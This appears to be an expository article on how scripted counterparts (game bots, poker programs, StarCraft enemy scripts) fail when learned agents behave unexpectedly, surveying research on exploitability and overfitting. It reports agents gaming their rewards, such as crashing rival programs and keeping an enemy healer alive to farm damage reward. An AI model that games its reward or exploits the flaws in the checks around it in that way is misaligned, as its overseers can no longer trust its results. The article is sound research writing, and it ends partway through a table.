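# Hand-coded systems that fail when learned agents behave in unforeseen ways

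## What a hand-coded counterpart takes for granted

Much software and many human procedures deal with other parties by fixed rules. Examples include the computer opponent in a video game, a web form that rejects malformed addresses, and a dispatcher's checklist. Whoever wrote the rules expected a certain range of behaviour from the other party. An AI system that learned its behaviour can act outside that range, often while doing exactly what its training rewarded, and the rules then produce results that nobody planned. Researchers and operators have encountered this problem in games, software testing, road traffic and aviation.

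In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of programs playing five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board without edges. Most students submitted conventional programs that search ahead through possible moves. One entry was a neural network evolved with SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), a method also used in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go* (Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen) to produce Go players with no built-in Go knowledge. Such methods generate many networks, score them, and create the next generation by varying the best. The tic-tac-toe network took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its move. Its output units used an exponential function, so it could choose squares extremely far from any existing mark. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts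 that the network evolved to open with such a move, which won many games. The rival programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

The move is worthless as tic-tac-toe, since a mark a million squares away blocks nothing and builds nothing. It worked because of how the rivals stored the board. If a program keeps a full rectangular grid that covers every mark, a mark a million rows and a million columns away needs a trillion cells, or a terabyte at one byte each, far beyond a student's machine in 1997. A plain list of occupied squares would have grown by one line. The grid was still a reasonable choice, because people and search programs play close to the existing marks, which keeps it small. The story is a recollection, one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. It doesn't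 include the number of games or the distances, but the mechanism is simple enough that the missing figures matter little.

### Policies, learners and best responses

The rival programs were *counterpart systems*, meaning programs, rule sets or human procedures with fixed responses that an agent must deal with. The evolved network was a *learned agent*, a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Both have a *policy*, the rule, written or learned, by which a player chooses its action in each situation. Such agents are often trained by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error toward a numerical reward. The tic-tac-toe network was evolved instead, with a high score serving the same purpose as reward.

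A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed counterpart. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that finding one is an ordinary single-agent problem, which standard reinforcement learning can attack. Mathematically, the counterpart's code is part of the environment, like the size of the board or the scoring rules. An agent can therefore find a flaw without intending to cheat or having any concept of an opponent. If a regularity in the counterpart raises the agent's reward, training will tend to strengthen the behaviour that triggers it.

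Machine-learning researchers call a situation *off-distribution* when it lies outside the range a system was designed for, tuned on or tested with. When an agent meets a counterpart, each has its own range, so it matters which one is meant.

The agent may face situations outside its training range. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, using 43 hand-written programs from two contests of the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 throws, and each throw is worth one point to the winner. A reinforcement learner that trained against all 43 programs won by about 220 points a match on average. When it trained against 33 of them and was tested on the other ten, it still won, but its margin fell by more than two fifths, to between 120 and 130 points.

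The agent may also be outside the range its counterpart was built for while doing exactly what its training prepared it to do. Evolution had selected the tic-tac-toe network's distant opening move, for example, and only the rival programs were unprepared for it. An alarm that detects inputs unfamiliar to the agent would never have gone off.

### Average performance and the worst case

Write u(c, p) for the payoff that counterpart c gets when it meets partner p. Three quantities then describe how good c is:

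average performance = E[u(c, p)], the expected payoff with p drawn from c's usual partners

worst case = min u(c, p), taken over all possible partners p

exploitability = v − min u(c, p), where v is the value of the game

The value of the game, v, is the average payoff that an optimal policy guarantees against any opponent. In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, so exploitability is the amount that a best response wins.

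A script for repeated rock-paper-scissors might always play the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one. Against an opponent who throws at random, the script is equally likely to win, lose or draw each round, so it averages 0. But a learner can use its own last throw to predict the script's next one. If the learner opens with rock, the script throws paper next, so the learner plays scissors. The script then throws rock, and the learner plays paper. The script throws scissors, the learner goes back to rock, and the cycle repeats. The learner wins every round after the first, so over 1,000 rounds the script's exploitability is close to 1,000, which is the maximum.

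No number of trials against random partners would have shown this. Every policy averages 0 against a random thrower, with the same spread of scores, so this script's record is indistinguishable from an optimal player's.

One such script is COPYBOT, a simple program that helped seed the first of the two contests. Lanctot and colleagues found that its worst opponent among the 43 took 997 out of 1,000 points from it. An opponent doesn't have to be sophisticated, or even trained for the game, to do nearly as well. The researchers had a small language model of 400 million parameters predict the next throw from the history of throws, and they took 981 points from COPYBOT by playing whatever beat the prediction.

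COPYBOT lost by 475 points on average against the whole population, so a trial with those opponents would have exposed its weakness. Whether an ordinary trial reveals a weakness depends on which opponents it includes. Even a varied group can make a program look better than it is. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Code-Space Response Oracles* that a player can beat most of a population and still be highly vulnerable to one member of it. RUSSROCKER4, a contest entry that predicts its opponent from statistical patterns in past throws, won by 172 points on average but lost by 530 to the opponent that did best against it. Hennes and colleagues therefore report a program's average score, its loss to its worst opponent in the population, and the average minus that loss. For RUSSROCKER4 this difference is about −357, well below the score of a program that throws at random.

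Exploitability does not measure how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, though the first is clearly the better player. They suggest also measuring how much training a learner needs to find the winning line. This is arguably the more useful measure for a counterpart about to meet learned agents, since a flaw that takes a few hundred games to find will surface much sooner than one that takes a hundred million.

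### Where the usual partners never go

These flaws lie in how a policy responds to situations that game theorists call *off-path*. Policies form an equilibrium if no party could gain by changing its policy alone. The situations that play reaches when all parties follow these policies are the equilibrium path, and the rest are off-path. A complete policy must specify a response to off-path situations too, but nobody sees that response carried out as long as all parties follow their usual policies.

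In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) study beliefs about off-path play and call the false ones "superstitions". In one of their examples, a peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4. A dictator has committed herself to a tax of 1 in peacetime and of the whole harvest in wartime, and war comes half the time. Planting earns the peasant 1.5 on average, so he plants. An econometrician finds from the records that low taxes brought in 1 and high taxes 4, and recommends high taxes always. The peasant starts eating his seed, and revenue falls to zero. The estimate fitted every year on record, but it failed because the econometrician treated the peasant's planting as a constant when it was a response to the old tax rule. Robert Lucas's criticism of this mistake is known as the Lucas critique.

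That error at least comes to light, because the revenue disappears. Other errors last longer because nothing in normal operation contradicts them. In a second example, two countries both grant monopolies to foreign investors on the advice of an international agency. When one occasionally refuses, the investors move everything to the other, so the agency records no investment wherever a country refuses. If both refused together, the investors would stay in both and each country's total welfare would be 4, compared with the 3.3 the agency measures under monopoly. But in the example they never refuse at the same time. Even if each refused independently one time in ten, both would refuse together only one time in a hundred.

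The same arithmetic applies to a script. A flaw that needs two unusual conditions together rarely shows up with the script's usual partners, and a flaw that needs something those partners never do doesn't show up at all. A flaw's distance from ordinary play also matters. Fudenberg and Levine report that their earlier work found that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about situations one step off the path of play, while false beliefs about situations two or more steps away can persist. The tic-tac-toe flaw was only one odd move away from an ordinary game, and it still survived until the tournament.

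The dictator can at least repeal her tax, but a script stays the same until a person reads the evidence of its failure and rewrites the rules. Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2005), in *Evolving Neural Network Agents in the NERO Video Game*, complained that most video games of the time had scripted characters, whose weaknesses remained however often players exploited them.

### Assumptions as half of a contract

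Engineers who assemble systems from parts can use an *assume-guarantee contract* to write down what each part takes for granted. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines such a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is a set of assumptions about the environment and G is a set of guarantees about behaviour. A component fulfils the contract if G holds in every environment that meets A. For example, a component's datasheet guarantees the listed performance as long as the temperature and input voltage stay within stated limits.

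When assumption A does not hold, the contract requires nothing of the component, which can crash without violating it. The contract of the losing tic-tac-toe programs could be written as "if all moves fall within a certain number of squares of each other, the program replies with a legal move", and under that contract none of them was defective. The students had never written down the condition about distance. Datasheets state voltage limits, but game scripts, web forms and dispatchers' checklists seldom come with a list of the behaviour they depend on.

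Contracts also show why learned agents in particular are hard to connect to hand-coded systems. An engineer connects two components by using the guarantees of one to establish the assumptions of the other, which requires a stated guarantee. If a component is hand-written, someone can often derive a guarantee from its code. A learned agent's behaviour is whatever training produced, so there may be no guarantee to use.

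Checking a component before release cannot close this gap because nobody can confirm assumptions about an environment until that environment is fixed, as Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. They propose adding a monitor that checks the assumptions while the system runs. In the tournament, one line of code that rejected coordinates beyond some limit would have been enough. Inputs usually reach a program through a software library that may change their format, so Sokolsky and colleagues also check before release that an alarm from the monitor would correspond to a real violation. A monitor can only check assumptions that somebody has written down.

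### Four kinds of failure

When an agent acts outside the range a counterpart was built for, the counterpart can fail in four ways:

- The agent exploits it: the rules run as written, and the agent gains at their expense, as a learner does against COPYBOT.
- It breaks: it crashes, stalls or stops responding.
- It misjudges: a monitor, grader or gatekeeper passes what it should stop, or stops what it should pass.
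- Agents overload it: it could handle any one of their requests, but not that many.

One event can belong to two of these. The tic-tac-toe network profited from its rivals' flaw, and it did so by breaking them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of problems between AI systems, instead sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can fall into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Seven risk factors, including selection pressures and security weaknesses, apply to all three. Hand-coded counterparts fit this scheme poorly because something like a web form has no goals to share or oppose. The survey also leaves out risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and a learner facing a fixed counterpart is formally a single-agent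 problem. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that exploit each other's weaknesses to repair their own and grow more capable, which a script cannot do.

Their experiment on driving conventions comes closest. They fine-tuned one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When paired in simulation, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. Both were learned systems, but each kept to its convention much as a script would. Each behaved as it had been trained to, but in a way the other had not been prepared for.

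Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and they recommend evaluating agents against diverse populations of partners. The rock-paper-scissors data give some idea of how well this works when the partners are hand-written. Lanctot and colleagues measured how much each of their 43 programs lost to the opponent in the population that beat it most heavily, and how much it lost to the best of eight learners trained specifically against it. The losses averaged 316 and 420 points a match respectively, so the varied population exposed about three quarters of the loss that the learners did. Finding more takes a stress test, a deliberate search for behaviour that makes a system fail. Poker researchers have built learned exploiters for this purpose.

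## Scripted opponents in football and StarCraft training

In team games, reinforcement learning agents often train against the scripted opponent that comes with the game. Over thousands of matches, this training is also an unintended stress test of the script. Researchers have looked closely at the results in football and StarCraft II. In both games, agents came to rely on particular rules in the script, and much of what they had learned was of little use against other opponents.

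### Charging forward

Google Research Football is a simulator that resembles commercial games such as FIFA. In 2020 Manchester City ran a contest on it that drew more than 1,000 teams of programmers. A full match has 11 players a side and lasts 3,000 time steps, which represent 90 minutes. At each step a player takes one of 19 actions, such as passing, shooting or moving. The simulator includes a hand-written bot that can control a whole team, with a difficulty setting of up to 1.0.

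In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained ten outfield players from scratch against the bot at full difficulty, while the simulator's rules controlled the goalkeeper. The players shared one neural network, which chose each player's action from that player's view of the match. The team gained 1 point for each goal it scored and lost 1 for each goal it conceded.

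The team reached an 80% win rate in 5 to 16 hours, depending on the hardware, but never reached it on the smallest set-up. On the fastest machine, with 300 processor cores and eight graphics cards, the team won 20% of its matches after 36 minutes, 60% after 3.3 hours and 80% after 4.9 hours. Each round of training took about 70 seconds and gathered up to 250 matches, so the team played roughly 60,000 matches in those five hours.

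The replays showed that every trained policy had learned to send its whole team into the bot's half, even when defending. An attacker is offside if a teammate passes forward while only one opponent, usually the goalkeeper, stands between the attacker and the goal line. With the trained players all upfield, any of the bot's attackers who had crossed the halfway line were in that position. The bot sometimes fails to detect offside, so it passed to them anyway and gave away a free kick. The trained team passed the free kick to a player who charged at the goal and shot, and the bot's defence was often too weak to stop the attack.

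Real teams also set offside traps, but they don't leave half the pitch empty. An opponent that kept its attackers onside until the pass would have had a clear run at goal. Song and colleagues concluded that the charge was overfitted to a glitch in the bot and would be easy for other opponents to exploit.

Two side experiments by Song and colleagues fit this account. In one configuration, the team failed to learn until the researchers reduced the penalty for conceding. It then learned to beat the bot, fastest when the penalty was a fifth of its usual size, and it also reached a high win rate with no penalty. Smaller penalties may have just made training more stable, as the researchers note. But a team that loses nothing by conceding has no reason to defend, and this team could beat the bot without defending. In the other experiment, they gave the network extra information about offside positions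 and the state of the match. This slowed learning, probably because the information mattered little against the bot. They restored it later, when the team faced opponents that set offside traps.

### Why the bot had to leave the training population

Song and colleagues wanted a team that played well in general, so they turned to population training, in which a learner faces a growing collection of policies instead of a single opponent. Their method, Policy-Space Response Oracles, repeats a cycle:

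1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the results in a table.
2. Compute an equilibrium mix of policies from the table.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to that mix.
4. Add the new policy to the population and start again.

Each new policy started from the previous one to save time. Its training stopped once it won more than 90% of its matches or reached a time limit.

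With the scripted bot in the starting population, the style of play stopped changing. The first policy trained against the bot and learned to charge. Each later policy inherited this tactic and needed only small improvements, such as more accurate shooting, to beat its predecessors. When two of these policies met, each team stood around the other's penalty area and neither defended.

Training kept returning to the charge because the bot defended poorly but attacked well enough to punish a team that had only begun to learn defending. Any step away from the charge therefore lowered the win rate, and training reversed it. Policy number 16 kept two players back to defend and lost to the bot. Number 17 trained against a mix of opponents that included the bot, and it gave up defending and beat the bot again. The researchers had added a small reward for staying close to opposing players, to encourage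 defence, but it did not outweigh the advantage of charging.

The table of results also contained loops in which some policy A beat policy B, B beat the bot, and the bot beat A. Game theorists call such results *non-transitive*, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. No ranking from weak to strong can be right in a loop, and beating the newest opponent is not evidence of progress. An equilibrium can handle loops by mixing opponents, but here that worked against the researchers. Whenever a policy drifted away from the charge, the bot beat it, so the bot stayed in the mix and pushed the next policy back toward the charge.

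Song and colleagues therefore removed the bot and filled the starting population with the best policies from other training runs. They then found that they could teach a style of play better by choosing the opponent than by changing the reward. The team made many pointless passes when rewarded for passing, but learned to pass well with only goals as a reward when it played against a team that pressed hard for the ball. In the last stage they also trained *exploiters*, policies that practise only against the newest version of the main team and then join the population, so that the main team has to fix the weaknesses they find. Each generation in this stage took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate, compared with five hours for beating the bot on the fastest machine.

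*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the built-in AI for its football opponents, at the default, medium difficulty of 0.6.

### A "very difficult" opponent that gave no orders

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that reduces the game to short battles. Each learned agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, and sees only what is near that unit. The agents have to cooperate to destroy an enemy team that the game controls. They win through skills such as concentrating their fire and *kiting*, which means retreating from a short-range enemy while shooting at it.

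The benchmark has 14 scenarios, which *SMACv2* (2022) sorts into even battles, battles against a larger enemy team, and those that require a particular trick. In the corridor scenario, for example, six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 enemies. SMAC became very popular, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as a standard testbed.

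According to the 2019 paper, StarCraft's built-in AI controls the enemy units at its "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this because the units behaved so simply. They tested it on three maps, including corridor. The agents chose actions at random with a fixed seed, so two runs could differ only if the enemy behaved differently. When the researchers changed the difficulty level, the enemy units behaved identically, and the agents' rewards agreed to at least ten decimal places. The units still behaved the same way when the researchers removed the AI player from the game, which left nobody controlling them.

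Michalski and colleagues concluded that the built-in AI almost certainly never gives these units an order. Their only order, from a short script in each map file, is to *attack-move* to a certain point, usually where the agents' units start. They march towards the point, attack anything they meet on the way, and guard the point once they arrive. The difficulty setting applied to the built-in AI, which had no part in the battle. Papers that reported high win rates against a "very difficult" opponent had therefore measured wins against units following this single scripted order.

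The scripted enemy is so predictable that agents hardly need to observe it. Ellis and colleagues, who built SMACv2, tried giving each agent only its own identity number and the current time step. According to *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two leading algorithms did about as well as with full information. Agents that can't see the enemy can only carry out a memorised sequence of moves, which works as long as the teams, the starting positions and the order given to the enemy are the same every time. SMACv2 therefore varies the teams and starting positions from battle to battle, though the enemy still follows a script.

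### The healer that the agents left alive

SMAClite is a free reimplementation of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II. Michalski and colleagues gave its enemy units the same single attack-move order as in SMAC and calculated the reward in almost the same way. Agents earn one point for each point of health they remove from the enemy, 10 for each enemy unit they destroy and 200 for winning. The program then rescales the total so that destroying the whole enemy team once is worth 20.

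On the map MMM2, agents trained with the algorithm MAPPO averaged a reward of 24.63. The enemy team on this map includes a medivac, an aircraft that heals other units but cannot heal itself. The agents destroyed it last, though a sensible player might shoot it down early. They even stopped shooting at damaged enemies while it healed them, because they could then earn more reward by removing the restored health. In SMAC's usual line-up for this map, the 12 enemy units have 885 points of health in total, so an average of 24.63 means that the agents removed about 280 points more than that, nearly a third of the total.

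The trick works because SMAClite's reward counts damage without subtracting healing, and the medivac follows a fixed rule that keeps it healing however often the agents exploit it. It doesn't work in SMAC, where the reward deducts any health the enemy regains. The best algorithms barely reached 17.5 on the same map there. Michalski and colleagues suspect that this deduction is an unintended flaw that confuses agents during training by penalising them for something they didn't do. They therefore left it out of SMAClite, which gave agents a reason to keep the medivac alive.

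Agents trained in SMAClite scored much lower on two maps when moved into SMAC without further training. The enemy units had the same order in both, but they behaved differently because the programs that move them differ in details such as how long an attack takes and how units avoid collisions. The average score fell from 24.63 to 6.70 on the MMM2 map. On the corridor map, where StarCraft's units were much better at surrounding the defenders, it fell from 20.25 to 4.48. The agents still did better than they had at the start of their training, so some of their skill carried over.

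### What happens when the script changes

By late 2026 researchers could measure this dependence directly. SMAX, another reimplementation of SMAC's battles, runs quickly on graphics cards and has enemy scripts that are easy to change. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) varied whether the enemy units shoot, how they choose whom to attack, whether they persist in that choice and where they move. These variations give 63 scripts, which three possible starting distances between the teams expand to 189 configurations.

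Two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, won almost every battle against the default script when they trained against it alone, but their win rates fell sharply against altered scripts. Training against several scripts helped only partly, as the algorithms then won about 60% of battles against the scripts they had trained on and about 20% against others.

The full results cover five battles and three sizes of training set. They also include LEICA, a method that Kim and colleagues developed for this problem.

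| Configurations in training / held out | MAPPO, seen | MAPPO, unseen | LEICA, seen | LEICA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 10 / 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 76.1% | 55.1% |
| 30 / 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 33.9% |

The table doesn't establish that more variety makes agents worse. Each row has different held-out configurations, and in the first row all six share one starting distance. Every method also trained for 10 million steps, however many scripts it had to learn. But the last row does show that variety alone achieved little. Seven of its ten held-out configurations differ from some training configuration in only one setting, such as moving towards the agents instead of the centre of the map. MAPPO trained on 30 configurations, including these similar ones, and still won only 17% of the unseen battles.

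Kim and colleagues also tried two more obvious remedies. Having the agents infer from the battle so far which script they were facing raised MAPPO's overall win rate on unseen configurations from 34.5% to 40.1%. Training against worst-case disturbances of the actions, a common way to make policies robust, did worse than ordinary training, with a win rate of 15.3% for a version built on MAPPO.

LEICA reached 59.5%. It gives agents an extra reward for changing the things that influence what the enemy does next. Early in training, these are mostly the agents' own positions, because a scripted unit's movements and targets depend partly on where its opponents stand. In effect, agents learn to steer scripts in general, which makes them less dependent on one script. But this works because every script in the study reacts by fixed rules. The study did not include StarCraft opponents that learn.

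### Mixed scripts and learned opponents

Several benchmarks now routinely vary the opponent. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng and colleagues, 2024) extended SMAC with editable enemy scripts. According to *MARPO* (2025), the benchmark mixes several scripted opponents, switches between their strategies at random, and lets learned agents control the enemy side as well. The aim is to stop agents from overfitting to one opponent. Deng and colleagues also tested agents against strategies they had not met in training, and found that the learned policies transferred poorly. Other researchers have used *SMAC-Hard*'s mixed opponents, for instance in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

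Another approach replaces the script with learned opponents. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) had already modified SMAC so that both teams could learn. The StarCraft+ project of Li and colleagues builds a benchmark on this idea. In its paired mode, two learning algorithms train against each other. In its mixed mode, one algorithm trains against nine fixed opponents in random order: eight learned policies and the built-in script.

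Win rates are much lower under these conditions. Many algorithms come close to 100% in ordinary SMAC, but in the mixed mode the best of eight averaged about 80% over ten scenarios, and none won more than half its battles when five marines faced six. Training in the new modes seems to produce stronger teams. Li and colleagues trained all eight algorithms in the paired mode, in the mixed mode and against the script alone, then had the resulting teams fight each other. Teams trained in either new mode won more often than the script-trained teams they faced, and their actions were more varied. Paired training did slightly better than mixed training, though it ran for 10 million steps instead of 2 million.

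Learned opponents can become narrow too. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents trained by playing each other at a game of capturing territory. Their win rates against each other looked normal throughout, but the win rate against a player that moved at random rose and then collapsed, because each agent had specialised in beating the other. Replacing one agent with a random player in a fifth of the training games prevented the collapse.

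*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats random opponents as noise, and trains a filter that recognises them and discards the experience gained against them. Its agents face a mixture of scripted and learned opponents and have to infer which kind they are fighting from their own limited view. On three small maps from an extended version of SMAC-HARD, the agents won 98% to 100% of battles against familiar opponents and 86% to 98% against unfamiliar ones. These rates are far better than the 60% and 20% in SMAX, but the maps have only three to five units a side and evenly matched teams, whereas the enemy outnumbers the agents in all five of Kim and colleagues' battles.

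The same study tested whether agents have to adapt to each opponent or can use one strategy against all of them. Adapting made little difference on the StarCraft maps but a large one in a football exercise in which one player runs at the goal with five opponents in pursuit. In that exercise, agents that adapted scored 47 goals in 100 attempts against familiar opponents and 37 against unfamiliar ones, while agents with a single strategy scored 12 and 14.

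### Was the script simply weak?

All of this may have a less interesting explanation, which is that the scripts were poor players, the learners were better, and the altered scripts that beat the learners were better still.

The original StarCraft enemy's team has one order and never changes its plan, which seems to weaken it considerably. An extra unit apparently helps a script much less than it helps even a mediocre learner. In Li and colleagues' experiments, COMA, the weakest of eight algorithms, won nearly every battle when it had six marines and its opponent had five, even against the strongest algorithm. In Kim and colleagues' battles, the scripted enemy also had extra units, but ordinary learners won almost every time against the default script.

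Some of the drop on unfamiliar scripts may also occur because those scripts are harder. In Kim and colleagues' largest training set, 5 of the 30 configurations have enemies that never shoot, while the enemies in all ten held-out configurations do. If MAPPO won every battle in those 5, its average win rate of 53.5% means that it won about 44% of battles in the other 25. That is still more than twice its 17% on the held-out set, so harmless enemies explain only part of the gap.

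There is more evidence that the football bot was a capable opponent. It beat policy number 16, which had learned some defending, and the researchers credited the bot with strong general skills. The simulator also has an optional action that lets the bot's logic decide what a player does, and learners with access to it improved much faster at first. Yet the bot lost to a reckless charge, so no single measure of strength accounts for all of these results.

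Kim and colleagues also weakened the enemy by replacing some of its actions with random ones. If the learners were winning simply because they were stronger, any added randomness should have helped them. At 40% random actions, MAPPO won 96% of its battles against familiar scripts, as expected. But at 10% it won only 28%, compared with 54% in the main experiment, where the enemy kept strictly to its scripts. The 10% randomness made the enemy slightly less competent but also less predictable, and MAPPO did worse against it, whether because the noise disrupted finished policies or because it interfered with their training.

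## Poker programs facing bet sizes they were not built for

In football and StarCraft, it is hard to tell whether learners beat a script because it was narrow or because it played poorly. This is easier to tell in poker, because the leading programs of the early 2010s were strong players and researchers can estimate how much each would lose to an opponent that exploits its flaws. An algorithm computed most of a program's policy, but the policy covered only a few bet sizes, and the program used a hand-written rule to interpret every other bet.

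The game is two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. One player starts the pot with a forced bet, the big blind, and the other adds half as much. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four betting rounds. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by almost any number of chips up to the whole stack (an all-in bet). If nobody folds, the better hand wins. Researchers measure results in big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 on average, and professionals consider a win rate of 0.05 sizable, according to Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) in *DeepStack*.

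### A menu of bets and a rule for the rest

Two-player limit poker, where the rules fix the size of each bet, has just under 10^14 decision points. The no-limit game has more than 10^160, because a player can often choose among thousands of bets. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) concluded that research on merging similar bets was critical.

Programmers therefore solved a much smaller game. They grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot and all-in. An algorithm then played this small game against itself until its policy came close to an equilibrium. For Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, this took several months on 961 processor cores, as Ganzfried (2015) recounts in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*.

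The solution to the small game contains no reply to a bet of 0.8 times the pot, so programs needed an *action translation* rule, which maps each real bet to one in the small game so that the program can look up a reply. The same problem arises in any game with many possible actions. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of an auction program that treats a bid of $150 as $200, and describes such rounding as standard practice until about 2017.

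### What rounding gives away

Suppose a player bets b times the pot, holding either a certain winner or a worthless hand. A bluff risks b times the pot to win the pot. If the defender continues with probability c, the bluff earns an average of (1 − c) − cb pots, which is zero when c = 1/(1 + b). Continuing less often makes bluffing profitable, and continuing more often loses too much to strong hands. The formula is only approximate in actual poker, because hands can improve as more cards appear.

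A player should continue rather than fold 67% of the time against a bet of half the pot, 57% against 0.74 of the pot and 50% against a pot-sized bet. A program built for only half-pot and pot-sized bets might round other bets to the nearer of the two. It then treats 0.74 as 0.5 and continues 67% of the time, which is too often against strong hands. It treats 0.76 as 1 and continues only 50% of the time, so it folds to too many bluffs. An opponent can exploit this by betting 0.74 with strong hands and 0.76 with worthless ones. Each bluff then earns 0.12 of the pot on average instead of nothing, and each strong hand earns about 0.07 of the pot more than it would if the program continued at the right rate.

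In *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron built opponents to exploit this flaw. Their target program could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, and it measured how close two bets were by their ratio. The border between a pot-sized bet p and an all-in bet a was therefore √(pa). With $4 in the pot and $998 left in each stack, the border was about $63, so the program treated a $63 bet as a $4 bet.

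One of the opponents ignored its cards. It called until three public cards were on the table, then made the largest bet that the program would still treat as pot-sized. In the next round it made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. In the example, the pot holds $130 by then, but the program counts only $12. An all-in bet is enormous compared with a $12 pot, so the program folds almost every hand. This opponent won $27 a hand, or 13.5 times the $2 big blind. The program would have lost only an eighteenth as much by folding every hand.

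More conventional opponents, which bet 0.75 or 1.25 times the pot where the program expected the pot, roughly broke even, so matches against them would not have revealed the problem. The winner of the previous year's computer poker competition had used the same kind of rounding. An opponent can also find the borders without the program's code. Schnizlein and colleagues could estimate them accurately within 100 hands.

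### Choosing between neighbours at random

Their remedy was to have the program choose at random between the two nearest bet sizes it was built to handle, favoring the closer one. The opponent that ignored its cards then lost 2.8 big blinds a hand. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card game small enough for exact calculation, the change reduced exploitability (the loss to a best response) in all 16 cases, by 9% to 59%.

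The odds in this scheme came from a plausible measure of similarity. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed a rule based on solutions of simplified poker games, the pseudo-harmonic mapping. If a bet of x pots lies between menu sizes A and B, the program reads it as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise as B. For A = 0.5, B = 1 and x = 0.8, this is (0.2 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.8), or one third. The program then continues 67% of the time in one third of cases and 50% of the time in the rest. The average is 55.6%, which is exactly 1/(1 + 0.8). The formula gives the right average for every bet between A and B, so there is no border for an opponent to exploit. Ganzfried and Sandholm found the rule much less exploitable than its predecessors, and about as good against programs from the 2012 competition.

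But a program that continues at the right rate still has the wrong pot size in its records for the rest of the hand. Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic rule when it played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2015. In one hand, it held an ace and a four and folded after betting about half its stack. It needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against the opponent's actual cards. The rule had treated an earlier raise as smaller than it was, so Claudico looked up its reply as if it had put in about 7,000 chips instead of almost 10,000. In another hand, a raise fell just below the smallest size Claudico was built to handle. The rule had only about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, but it did, and Claudico later folded a good hand with three quarters of its stack in the pot.

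Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, went through the logs with Ganzfried and agreed that both folds were reasonable for the pot size in Claudico's records. Ganzfried had the impression that Polk considered this problem the program's biggest weakness. Adding more bet sizes to the simplified game narrows the gaps between them, but the game soon becomes too large to solve. Some programs from the University of Alberta made unusual bets, which were bad in themselves, to bring the real pot back in line with their records.

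### Local best response

Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game with 10^160 decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute, *local best response* (LBR), which looks only one action ahead. It needs access to the program's policy and works as follows:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all the private hands the program could hold, given LBR's own cards.
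2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the program takes that action with that hand, then rescales the total to 1.
3. For each bet it considers, it calculates the expected gain on the assumption that the program either folds at once or both players check until the end.
4. It makes the most profitable bet or call, or folds if none has a positive value.

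If the pot is P, the amount needed to call is d, the program folds with probability F, and LBR otherwise wins with probability w, then raising by a is worth

F·P + (1 − F)·[w(P + a) − (1 − w)(d + a)]

LBR plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's worst-case loss.

Lisý and Bowling tested two Alberta programs from earlier competitions and the programs that finished second and third in 2016. They could not test the 2016 winner in time, but expected it to be highly exploitable. The table gives losses in big blinds per hand.

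| Program | LBR may only fold or call | Most damaging setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
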